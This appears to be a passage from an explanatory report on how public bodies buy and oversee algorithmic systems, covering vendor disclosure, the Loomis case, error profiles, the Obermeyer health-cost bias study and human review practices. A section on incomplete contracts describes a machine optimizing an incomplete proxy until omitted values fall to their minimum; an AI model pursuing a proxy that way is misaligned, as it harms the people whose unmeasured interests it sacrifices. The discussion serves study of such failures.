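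Even on this route, cities usually apply criteria from ordinary software purchases: security, ease of use, and whether the product works with their other systems. Buyers of ordinary software tend to assume that it does what its programmers intended, so these criteria don't normally cover how good a system's predictions are or whether the vendor trained it on people like the city's residents. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use the product, and several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before the problems appeared. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and then found that its contract entitled it to only five phone calls.

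Other ways of acquiring a system skip most of these steps. Below a price limit, which varies from city to city, an employee can pay with a government purchasing card and accept the vendor's standard terms. Free pilots, free online services and donations usually fall under the same limit. Palantir, a data analytics company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, usually without adding terms of its own.

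Vendors sometimes add AI features to software a city already uses, so the city gets them without buying anything new. Employees described struggling to switch off these features because the software was part of their basic infrastructure. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities without a formal tender. This is a plausible impression from interviews, but they did not count purchases, and their sample leans toward large cities. Most attempts to reform AI procurement add questions to the tender documents, so they miss AI acquired without a tender. A price limit is also a poor guide to the risk of AI. It made sense when low-cost purchases were simple goods such as office supplies, but a free AI tool can affect thousands of residents.

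Three of the cities had set up a separate AI review that also covered cheap and free tools, but it worked only if somebody told the reviewers that a tool existed. One city kept its reviewers informed by running all its purchases through a single online system, but this was uncommon.

### What vendors disclose

A city may ask a vendor good questions and still not get answers. City employees told Johnson and colleagues about vendors that refused to say whether the city's data would train their models, or how accurate a system was for different demographic groups. Vendors often justified these refusals by claiming intellectual property. In a city where policy made the AI review compulsory, an IT director rejected a vendor that called basic performance figures "proprietary". Elsewhere, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead anyway.

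Some buyers also can't use the answers they get. One privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for R-squared, a measure of how well a model fits the data, but did not know what value would be good enough.

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, tried to solve the first problem with a standard form. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions about how a system works, what data it learned from and how well it performs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies. Two researchers separately scored the forms from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive disclosure), then settled disagreements by discussion.

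Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose, for which 16 of the 39 got the top mark. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark and 10 got the middle one. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed. Even vendors with the middle mark rarely said which places or people their data came from.

The information on performance was no better. Twenty-one forms contained no results, although 18 of these named a measure, such as accuracy. Vendors that gave results often gave a single figure from a private test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had tested on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products. One vendor reported that its tool cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent, which doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

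These forms probably overstate how much vendors generally disclose, since firms that refused to fill one in are missing from the sample. But the scores measure only what vendors were willing to write in a largely public document, and a buyer may learn more in a meeting.

The better-informed buyers used the forms in roughly this way, treating a vague answer as a reason to ask another question. Some vendors became more open once they trusted the agency. Other buyers wanted to judge from the form whether a product was good enough, and mostly could not. They often relied instead on security and management certificates, which show that a company has sound general practices but not that its model is accurate or fair. A finance specialist in one city wanted no technical detail, only an explanation of how the product would solve the problem. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete.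 Kuehnert and colleagues advise it not to certify products based on the forms alone, which seems right given what the forms contain.

### State v. Loomis

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge may consider a risk score when nobody in court can explain how it was calculated. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him high-risk. Its maker, Northpointe, had disclosed the tool's 137 questions but withheld their weights as a trade secret. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

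Loomis argued that he had not been allowed to see information the judge relied on. The court upheld the sentence. *Privatizing Sentencing*, a student note in the *Columbia Law Review*, recounts that the court reasoned partly that Loomis could check the facts that went into his score, and partly that the sentencing judge knew no more than Loomis did about how COMPAS worked. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but called the court's lack of understanding "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked, but "few answers were available".

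Comparing what the judge and the defendant have seen is a reasonable test of fairness when the judge may have seen a document the defendant has not. It is a poor test when a supplier withholds information from both, because then no amount of secrecy would count as unfair. Loomis could have corrected a wrong answer to one of the 137 questions, but he had no way to argue that a question counted for too much.

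### Do developers exercise public power?

*Privatizing Sentencing* argues that the debate about algorithms in court has overlooked the people who make them. A developer has to define reoffending, for instance as any arrest within ten years or a conviction within one, and choose which records and factors to use. It also draws the lines between low, medium and high risk, and so judges how much risk society should accept. Sentencing guidelines and mandatory penalties contain similar judgments, but anyone can read them.

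The note therefore describes a delegation to a private company. Kentucky's legislature, for example, requires judges to consider the results of a risk assessment. If a company supplies the tool, the company decides much of what those results mean, and the constitutional limits that bind a judge do not ordinarily bind the company. (Whether a state may lawfully hand over that much is a separate question.)

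Developers plainly make these choices, as the note argues. How much power they gain depends on how far judges follow the score, and the note offers less evidence on that. Its main example is Paul Zilly, who had agreed with prosecutors on one year in jail for theft. After seeing his COMPAS score, the judge rejected the deal and gave him two years in prison. The judge later reduced the sentence and said that without COMPAS it would probably have been a year and a half. By that estimate the score had added six months, but this is one case, and the note concedes that other judges may ignore a score they don't understand.

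Courts and cities need information they can use. According to the note, publishing the source code would probably not provide it, because few judges or defendants could understand the code.

### When is secrecy justified?

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a test for what a decision-maker should have to reveal. Their premise is that those who design or use algorithmic systems act on behalf of the public. This is the ordinary view of government agencies. They extend it to private employers and lenders because laws against discrimination give such firms duties to the public. That extension is more debatable, but the case for disclosure by public bodies doesn't depend on it.

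The interests of these parties can differ from the public's at two stages. A designer may choose a cheap or convenient proxy whose mistakes harm other people. Later, the designer or the agency may resist disclosure because it would expose that choice. Automation moves the self-interested choice to an earlier point but does not remove it. Amazon, for example, trained a tool for screening job applicants on its own hiring history, and the tool put women at a disadvantage.

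Decision-makers usually defend secrecy by saying that people would game the system or that rivals would steal it. Cofone and Strandburg accept that both dangers exist, but argue that nobody should take either claim on trust, because a party with something to hide would make the same claims.

They argue that gaming is a serious threat only if four conditions hold. The proxy must be loose enough to allow gaming. The disclosure must concern something people can change, and the change must be worth the effort or expense. The change must also improve a person's result without making them more deserving. Someone who takes a course because an employer's system rewards it is not gaming the system if the job needs the skill the course teaches.

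The Polish ministry kept its scores secret on the grounds that people would cheat, which was a reasonable concern for some questions. A person who had registered to get health insurance could easily avoid four points by claiming to want help finding work, without becoming more employable. The concern did not apply to age or sex, which people cannot change to suit a formula, and it did not justify withholding the scores from parliament.

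Defenders of trade secrets argue that companies will not invest in a product that rivals can copy at once. Cofone and Strandburg find this argument weak when a government commissions a custom system, because the contract price already pays for development. The argument is stronger for a product that a company develops at its own expense and sells to many customers.

Ordinary trade secrets tend not to stay secret, because competitors take the product apart or invent it themselves. A competitor can hardly take apart a scoring system whose results are scattered over thousands of people, and may have no access to the data behind it. The secret can therefore last much longer than the investment justifies. The market also rewards good work only if buyers can recognize it, and a buyer may be unable to judge a scoring system even after using it for years.

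### Two systems that are both 90 percent accurate

Cofone and Strandburg want every important system to come with an error profile, a count of each kind of mistake, broken down by social group. It shows how a system fails without revealing how it works. Suppose a county gets 1,000 reports, and in 100 of them a child is in danger. Two vendors offer these systems:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
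| Children in danger whom it misses (of 100) | 20 | 80 |
| Safe families it flags (of 900) | 80 | 20 |
| Total mistakes | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Families to investigate | 160 | 40 |

Both vendors can truthfully advertise 90 percent accuracy. A third vendor whose system flagged nobody could do the same, since it would be wrong only about the 100 children in danger. If a missed child is nine times as bad as a needless visit, System A's errors total $20 \times 9 + 80 = 260$ and System B's total $80 \times 9 + 20 = 740$.

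A county short of investigators might still prefer System B, because it creates a quarter of the work and the children it misses are unlikely to complain. A county that fears a scandal might err the other way and flag families on slight evidence. Cofone and Strandburg regard a large imbalance between the two kinds of error as a warning sign, especially when the more frequent error is also the one that harms the decision-maker less.

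Breaking errors down by group can reveal more. Suppose 300 of the 900 safe families live in a poor district and get 60 of System A's 80 false alarms. One in five safe families in that district then faces a needless investigation, compared with one in thirty elsewhere. In an example from Cofone and Strandburg, a system with an error rate of 10 percent is right 97 percent of the time for one group and 65 percent for another, which is possible if the second group makes up about 22 percent of the people.

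A suspicious profile would shift the burden of proof to the decision-maker, which would have to justify the pattern or disclose more. If both kinds of mistake are rare in every group, there is less reason to demand disclosure. If both are common, Cofone and Strandburg would override nearly all claims of secrecy, because the system has little worth stealing and gaming could hardly make its results worse.

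The proposal is difficult to carry out because someone must know the right answers. In child protection, nobody knows what happened in every family that the county left alone. A vendor could count mistakes by treating court removals as the right answers, but the profile would then inherit the faults of that label. Cofone and Strandburg suggest approximations, such as a careful review of a sample of cases, and want the method disclosed too. They add that a vendor with no profile has failed a minimum standard.

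Unequal error rates can also arise without bias. If danger is more common in one group, even a score that is equally well calibrated for both will usually raise more false alarms among that group's safe families. It is therefore sensible to treat a disparity as a reason to ask questions, not as proof of bias. Cofone and Strandburg do this, but they are too generous when they say that matching error profiles make it reasonable to conclude that a system is unbiased, because two groups can have identical error rates against a label that is itself unfair to one of them.

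### What vendors can fairly keep back

Vendors have better reasons to withhold information than their forms suggest. Freedom of information laws may let competitors obtain what a company writes to a government, and the vendors who spoke to Kuehnert and colleagues worried about this a great deal. The risk is greatest for small firms with no legal department. One vendor said it would not disclose its methods because "that's our edge". A rival could quickly copy that edge if it lies in how the company adapted a model or worded its instructions to it.

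This is a good reason to keep code, weights and instructions out of a public form, but it doesn't apply to most of what the forms left out. A vendor can state what its system predicts, where the data came from and whom they cover, how it tested the system, what the system's error profile is, and where the system should not be used, without helping anyone copy it. A company with a bad error profile may lose customers, but that is an intended effect of disclosure.

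Cofone and Strandburg recommend showing sensitive details to fewer people. An expert agency can examine the model, or an independent auditor can do so under a confidentiality agreement. A court can order disclosure only to the other side's lawyers and experts, although *Privatizing Sentencing* notes that this may conflict with a criminal defendant's right to a public trial. Each of these intermediaries also needs oversight, particularly an auditor paid by the company it audits.

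### Models built on other companies' models

Some vendors leave questions blank because they don't know the answers. Many build their products on another company's large general-purpose model, and several told Kuehnert and colleagues that they could not describe the training data because their supplier had never disclosed it. One suggested that the form include a standard option for common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

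Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used software to search for public documents about 36 major model developers and extract the business relationships in them. The resulting map includes about 9,700 organizations. Public documents omit private deals, so the map will often lack the links behind a particular city's chatbot. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) reports that AI supply chains often have little documentation of who depends on whom.

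*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a user may not know about a risk that arose further up the supply chain. A supplier may keep the risk confidential, or may not have noticed it. The risk may also come from the way several firms' components interact, in which case it appears only once the system is in use. Better paperwork helps only with risks that some supplier knows about.

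For hiring systems, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends that each party document what it contributed, from training data to final settings. It also recommends that vendors disclose whether they pass applicants' data to other companies or use it to retrain models that affect other clients. A public buyer could require both in its contract, but only if the buying process lets it negotiate the terms.

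A buyer can also test the finished product on its own cases. This requires the system's outputs and a set of reliable answers, but no knowledge of the training data or of the companies further up the chain. One city in the study by Johnson and colleagues tested a gunshot detection system this way. The vendor had supplied neither performance figures nor advice on how to measure performance, so the staff devised their own measures. Many employees elsewhere thought that testing was the vendor's job, though a vendor has little reason to report bad results. The results of such a test apply only to the version tested. If the company at the top of the chain changes its model, the city has to test again, and it may not hear about the change unless its vendor does.

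## What goes wrong when the delegator understands only part of the task?

Before the city could test its gunshot detection system, its staff had to decide what counted as good performance. A delegator that cannot do this cannot judge the results it gets. It may also be unable to specify everything it wants, or to see how the delegate reaches its results. These gaps often occur together but need different remedies. For example, a county that understood every weight in a model might still have chosen the wrong outcome for it to predict.

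### What the objective leaves out

An employer who tells a clerk to clear a backlog doesn't add that the clerk must not destroy the files. Economists call agreements with such gaps incomplete contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing AI systems to drafting contracts. Designers and drafters both lose part of their intention when they turn it into terms that someone or something else will act on. A clerk fills the gaps with common sense and a wish to keep the job, but a training procedure has neither and improves only what its builders measure.

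*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out how much harm an omission can do. In its model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world and wants more of each. A machine acts for that person, but its objective is a proxy that includes only $J < L$ of those attributes. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The machine keeps raising the proxy, which is its only connection to what the person wants.

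If this process converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it slightly, freeing some of the limited resource for an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the process could not have converged.

The paper's example is a website that ranks content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The numbers below are made up but obey that limit, and no attribute can fall below zero.

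| | Start | Later | Later still | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7.07 |
| Engagement | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7.07 |
| Diversity | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Well-being | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Proxy** | 6 | 10 | 14 | 14.1 |
| **True value** | 18 | 20 | 16 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while the true value improves at first and then falls below its starting point. Someone who saw only the first two columns would think the proxy was working well. Because of the squares, each extra unit of an attribute takes up more room the more of that attribute there already is. With revenue at 3 and diversity at 6, an extra unit of revenue takes up about as much room as half a unit of diversity. With revenue at 7 and diversity at 1, the trade-off is about seven units of diversity for one of revenue.

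The damage in the table is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. In those cases, any incomplete proxy can leave the person arbitrarily badly off. The theorem requires that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of feasible states above any given level of utility must be compact). Roughly, this condition holds when each further increase in an attribute adds less utility relative to the resources it uses.

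The theorem describes a machine that never stops and never gets a new objective. Public bodies mostly use weaker systems. A model that ranks families has an effect only when the county moves its investigators toward the high scores, and the county's budget stops that process fairly early. The theory is therefore a good reason to ask what a label leaves out, but it doesn't estimate the harm in a particular office.

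One remedy is to stop the machine from changing anything that the proxy omits, so that gains in the proxy are real gains. This is hard because a designer who could list everything that needs protecting could have put it in the objective. The other remedy is to update the objective regularly, each time including whatever the person currently cares about most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this helps, as long as the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how fast the person reacts. A public body can update its objective by revising the target label, but it may react slowly, as with Allegheny County's two-year wait for outcomes.

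### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

The best-known example of a label with a serious omission comes from American health care, though the data are now more than ten years old. Many health systems run programs that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to find the patients who need the help most. By industry estimates, such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

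In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product. They had its inputs, its predictions and the patients' later health records, a combination that outsiders rarely get. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for its program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

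At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. To measure how this affected the program, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

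The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its builders had trained it to predict a patient's medical costs in the following year, and it did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients incurred $5,147 in costs the following year and White patients $4,995. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found little wrong.

Cost reflects the care people receive, so it misses untreated illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including poor transportation, jobs and child care that leave no time for appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors' biases. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately was therefore bound to underestimate Black patients' need for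 care relative to that of equally sick White patients.

The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent of risk when the label was total cost, 21.0 percent when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The top group in the total-cost model accounted for 16.5 percent of all spending and 10.5 percent of active chronic conditions, compared with 12.1 and 14.8 percent in the chronic-conditions model. A hospital that mainly wants to control spending could therefore defend the total-cost label, but one that mainly wants to treat the sickest patients should prefer the chronic-conditions label.

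Doctors made the enrollment decision for most patients, so they could have corrected for bias in the scores, but they changed little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have produced 26.9 percent. The study concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by its own test the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent was not statistically significant.

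Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reports that Optum, which makes the algorithm, called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. Hospitals can do this, but the enrollment figures suggest that the other data made little difference at this hospital. The company also repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process.

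The study shows how an omission can affect a ranking, but it doesn't demonstrate the runaway decline described in the theorem, because nobody measured whether untreated illness grew while the algorithm was in use.

### What has changed since then

New York authorities opened an investigation and wrote, in a letter quoted in the AI Incident Database, that the results were "unlawful in New York" whether or not anyone had intended them. Federal rules came later. The Federal Register (2024) published a rule on discrimination in health programs with a section on "patient care decision support tools". That section, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, bans discrimination through such tools and requires organizations to make reasonable efforts to find the ones that use race, sex, age or certain other traits as inputs.

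That duty to search would have caught the algorithm in the study only by chance. A hospital would have had to list the algorithm because it used age and sex, but race was not an input and the bias came from the label. The general ban is broader, but it depends on somebody noticing the problem.

Enforcement is uncertain too. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* gave May 1, 2025 as the compliance deadline but noted that a reorganization and changing priorities had made the government's intentions unclear. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced that a federal court had struck down part of the rule in a case about its gender-identity provisions, but that core protections remained in effect.

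Cost is still used as a proxy. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025), a trade publication, reports that the government bases payments to Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, on spending patterns. Researchers tested two corrections using the claims of 4.3 million people. One added "fair spending" targets for particular racial and ethnic groups to the formula, and the other kept the formula unchanged and adjusted the payments afterward.

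Methods for finding a bad label have improved. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a technique that compares candidate labels using a small sample. In the health-cost case, it needed 1,024 records, about 3 percent of those available, to pick the least biased label. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* proposes that developers and health systems audit the label together before deployment, asking what it measures and for whom. It also proposes that they keep reporting who enrolls, since people offered a place may not accept it. Both methods can compare only labels that someone has thought of and recorded.

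### Who decides when the delegator knows less

The researchers could find the fault because they knew the label and had the data. Delegators often know much less about how a system reaches its results. Dowding and Taylor give three explanations, drawn from Burrell's work. The owner may keep the details secret, as vendors often do by contract. The person examining the system may lack the technical training. Or the system may be too large for anybody to follow, like an early version of ChatGPT, which performed about 175 billion calculations to choose each word.

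Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority gives a way to estimate what this ignorance costs. A delegator has the formal right to choose among several options. Some are terrible, so nobody wants to pick blindly. The delegator may find out for itself which option is best, and then it simply chooses that one. If it doesn't find out, it has to rely on the delegate, who may know and will propose the option that the delegate likes best. If neither of them knows, nothing happens. The delegator's expected benefit, before subtracting the cost of finding out, is

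$$E \cdot B + (1-E)\cdot e \cdot \alpha \cdot B.$$

- $B$ is the benefit to the delegator of its best option.
- $E$ is the probability that the delegator learns for itself which option that is.
- $e$ is the probability that the delegate learns which option the delegate prefers.
- $\alpha$ is the share of $B$ that the delegator can expect from the delegate's favorite. It is 1 if their interests match perfectly.

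The delegate has real authority when the delegator doesn't know and the delegate does, which happens with probability $(1-E)\,e$.

Let $B = 100$, $\alpha = 0.7$ and $e = 0.9$. A delegator that works out half the cases for itself has $E = 0.5$ and an expected benefit of $50 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 70 = 81.5$, and the delegate in effect decides 45 percent of the time. If the caseload grows and the delegator can work out only one case in ten, the benefit falls to $10 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 70 = 66.7$. The delegate then in effect decides 81 percent of the time, even though the delegator's formal right to decide has not changed.

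The delegator loses much more control than benefit, because this delegate's goals are mostly the same as the delegator's. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the same loss of knowledge would cut the benefit from 63.5 to 34.3. Ignorance therefore does more harm when the two sets of goals match poorly, but a delegator that knows little about its cases will also have trouble telling how well they match.

Opacity matters here because an explanation can let a supervisor learn about a case with little effort. A supervisor who reads that a score is high because of three earlier reports can check whether those reports were about the same family. If the screen shows only a number, the supervisor has to investigate the case from the beginning or accept the score.

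Aghion and Tirole's model describes human subordinates, who decide how hard to work, and parts of it don't carry over to software. A subordinate whose boss is likely to overrule them has little reason to study the options, so a boss who is too busy to interfere can end up with better-informed staff. An overloaded manager who relies on a trained machine-learning model doesn't get this benefit, because the software's accuracy doesn't improve when people stop checking it.

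In the model, a subordinate who has no idea proposes nothing, so the worst outcome is a missed opportunity. A scoring system normally returns a number for every case, including those where it has no good basis for one. If acting on a baseless score causes a loss of 100, the benefit falls by a further $(1-E)(1-e) \times 100$. In the example with $\alpha = 0.7$, the benefit becomes 76.5 for the better-informed delegator and 57.7 for the less-informed one. Builders can make a system abstain when it is uncertain, but they have to think of doing so and estimate the uncertainty well.

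The model also assumes that the delegator knows $\alpha$. Nobody knows it for a new system, and it may differ between groups of people. The health-care algorithm served its users' purposes less well for Black patients than for White ones, and a single average would have hidden the difference.

### When nobody can judge the result

A delegator can do without an explanation if it can tell good results from bad ones. Most people cannot follow what a pharmacist does, but they notice if the medicine doesn't work. A risk assessor's work is much harder to judge, because a single outcome is weak evidence about a probability. If the assessor estimates a family's risk at 15 percent and the family comes to no harm, the estimate may have been accurate or far too high.

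The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases and raised false alarms in 17 percent of the stays without sepsis. Only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. These figures imply that about 66 of every 1,000 stays involved sepsis, and that the model would flag 22 of those, miss 44 and raise about 159 false alarms.

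Hospital staff are experts on sepsis, but the review points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge from that how well a model works across a population. A doctor might well notice that most alerts are wrong. Missed cases are harder to notice, because a patient whom the model overlooked looks like any other patient without an alert. To measure how well the model works, someone has to collect the results across patients and count both kinds of error.

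### Losing the ability to take the task back

Counting a system's errors requires people who know the right answers, and successful delegation tends to remove them. An office that gives its routine cases to a system needs fewer experienced officials. Those who stay see fewer ordinary cases, and new staff learn to operate the system instead of doing the work. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this is a gradual fall in $E$, the probability that the principal is informed, and real authority passes to the system without anyone deciding that it should.

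The office is then locked in. It could still switch the system off, but it would have to hire and train people to do the work, and the people who could have trained them have left. The vendor knows this when the contract comes up for renewal. The Dutch student grant agency moved a long way toward this position when clerks replaced its officials.

Political scientists call the underlying problem the competence-control dilemma. Wuttke and colleagues take the idea from Abbott, Genschel, Snidal and Zangl's work on governing through intermediaries. A delegator wants a capable delegate, but the further the delegate's competence exceeds the delegator's, the harder the delegate is to monitor or overrule, and power may shift to the delegate. Wuttke and colleagues call the result "failure by success" because real early gains in speed and cost encourage an office to delegate more and keep fewer of the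 people who could check the work.

They derive this from theory and do not measure whether any office has lost its skills. How much such a loss matters probably depends on the task. An office can relearn fairly quickly how to check a tax form for missing fields, but learning to judge whether a child is in danger takes years of seeing families. An office can also slow the loss by having staff decide a sample of cases without the system, though a manager looking for savings will be tempted to cut this practice.

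### How the public reacts

Voters are the first delegators in the chain and know the least about these systems. Wuttke and colleagues tested their reactions in a survey experiment in the United Kingdom. They recruited 1,201 people from the online panel Prolific, matching the population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analyzed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of how a government office works, one each on tax returns, welfare benefits and bail.

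Every description came in five versions, assigned at random. One described human officials, who were careful but slow and sometimes inconsistent. Another described an AI system and its benefits, such as faster refunds and lower costs. The other three repeated those benefits, and each added a problem. In the dependency version, the office could no longer manage without the system. In the contestability version, people could hardly challenge its decisions, and in the assessability version, nobody knew how it reached them. Participants then rated how much they trusted the government and how strongly they felt that people were losing control of its decisions, both on scales from 1 to 7. The table compares the AI versions with the human one, where trust averaged 3.21 and loss of control 4.14.

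| Version | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| AI with benefits | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| Benefits, but dependency | −0.51 | +1.29 |
| Benefits, but hard to contest | −0.45 | +1.22 |
| Benefits, but hard to assess | −0.55 | +1.29 |

The purely favorable version raised both trust and the feeling of lost control, so people can approve of a system and still feel that it leaves them with less say. The three problems had large effects on perceived control, between 0.84 and 0.89 standard deviations. After reading about human officials, 45.4 percent of people wanted the state to use more AI, whereas after reading about any of the three problems, between 65.6 and 70.5 percent wanted it to use less.

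The effects on trust are less consistent than the averages suggest. For welfare benefits, the dependency version lowered trust by 0.24 points and the contestability version by 0.20, but neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Human officials in the story took four to six weeks per application, which may have made even a flawed AI system look tolerable.

The wording also accounted for much of the reaction. In the tax scenario about contestability, the official becomes "a mere rubber stamp for what the machine proposes", and the whole system "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Almost anyone would trust such an office less. No version described human officials who were equally unaccountable, so the experiment cannot show how much of the reaction was to AI and how much was to bad government. Wuttke and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios were hypothetical and the sample was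 not random. The result for the purely favorable version is perhaps the most informative, since nothing in that text encouraged people to feel that they had lost control.

### Are human officials any easier to understand?

Defenders of learning systems reply that human officials are opaque too. A screener can explain why she sent one family to investigation and turned away another, but the reasons she gives may not be the ones that moved her. Dowding and Taylor similarly argue that people can never be certain what another person is thinking, even when that person is being honest, whereas an auditor can in principle inspect a program's code and data. Auditors can also run a model on thousands of old cases and count its mistakes, whether or not anyone understands how it works.

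Much of this is right. If a model is wrong in 10 percent of cases, a test on 10,000 cases would measure that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. For an official who has decided only 50 cases with known outcomes, the margin is about 8 points, which is too wide to tell whether the official is excellent or rather poor. A tester can also change one fact in a file and run the model again, while an official who sees the same file twice may remember it or be in a different mood. Obermeyer and colleagues' study is good evidence for the reply. They found the bias, traced it to the choice of label and helped reduce it by 84 percent. A hospital whose doctors had the same bias might never have found out, and would have had no label to change.

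The argument works best when the test has reliable answers, its cases resemble future ones, and someone actually runs it. Spotting missing fields on tax returns comes close to meeting these conditions. An office that insisted on understanding such a system before using it might reject a better service for no good reason.

Testing fails when the only answers available to test against are the proxy itself. Checking the health-care algorithm against more patients' costs would only have measured more precisely how well it predicted cost rather than need. The opacity of human reasoning matters less here, since a doctor told to find patients who need help knows that "need" doesn't mean "expensive", even if nobody spells it out.

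The correct answers can also be unknown for the people who matter most, such as the families that a county turned away. This weakens the claim that a model's error rate is known, but it is no reason to prefer officials, because human decisions have the same problem.

Scale also spreads mistakes. An official with a strange prejudice affects only her own caseload, and her colleagues' different decisions may reveal it. A model applies the same mistake to every case in every office that uses it, and there is no second opinion to compare it with unless somebody arranges one. Testing on thousands of cases is most useful when a mistake could affect thousands of people, but the hospitals that installed the sepsis model could have done this for years and didn't.

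Even a good test measures only a model's average performance. A man whose benefits have stopped wants to know why the office decided against him, and he can't learn that from an error rate of 3 percent. An official may give him a poor or insincere reason, but he can dispute it, and a supervisor can compare it with the file. Test results are usually the better guide for choosing between a model and a group of officials, but to correct a single case, somebody must be able to examine the facts and work out what the decision should have been. That is the skill an office is most likely to lose once the model is doing well.

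## What do the people who review the results actually do?

Reviewers are supposed to work out what the decision in each case should have been, and they can usually override the system if they disagree with it. Whether they do depends on everyday details, such as what the screen shows, how many cases are waiting, how much work a disagreement causes and whether anyone will look at it afterwards.

### From twelve minutes to about one second

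In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers spend a good deal of time deciding which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. Martin Eiermann and three co-authors, including Wildeman, transcribed recordings of 41 of these teams' meetings, which covered 207 reports. The average review took 12 minutes, including about three minutes on the family's history, four and a half on the new allegations and almost three on discussion. Reviews ranged from one minute to 40.

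In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the diagnosis did not match the test or procedure, and a doctor then signed the rejections in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the process took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care, and that the software was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI. Even if Cigna is right about all of this, nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can hardly have made an independent judgment on each claim.

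Having more time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will judge more independently. In Spain, a woman who reports an assault by her partner spends at least a couple of hours on the process, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020). The police officer then reportedly nearly always keeps the computer's risk rating.

### How VioGén rates the risk

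VioGén estimates the risk that a man will attack his current or former partner again. Spain's Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. An officer fills in a form, which since 2019 has had 35 indicators, such as whether the man used a weapon or has threatened suicide. Each indicator present adds points, and the total determines the woman's risk level.

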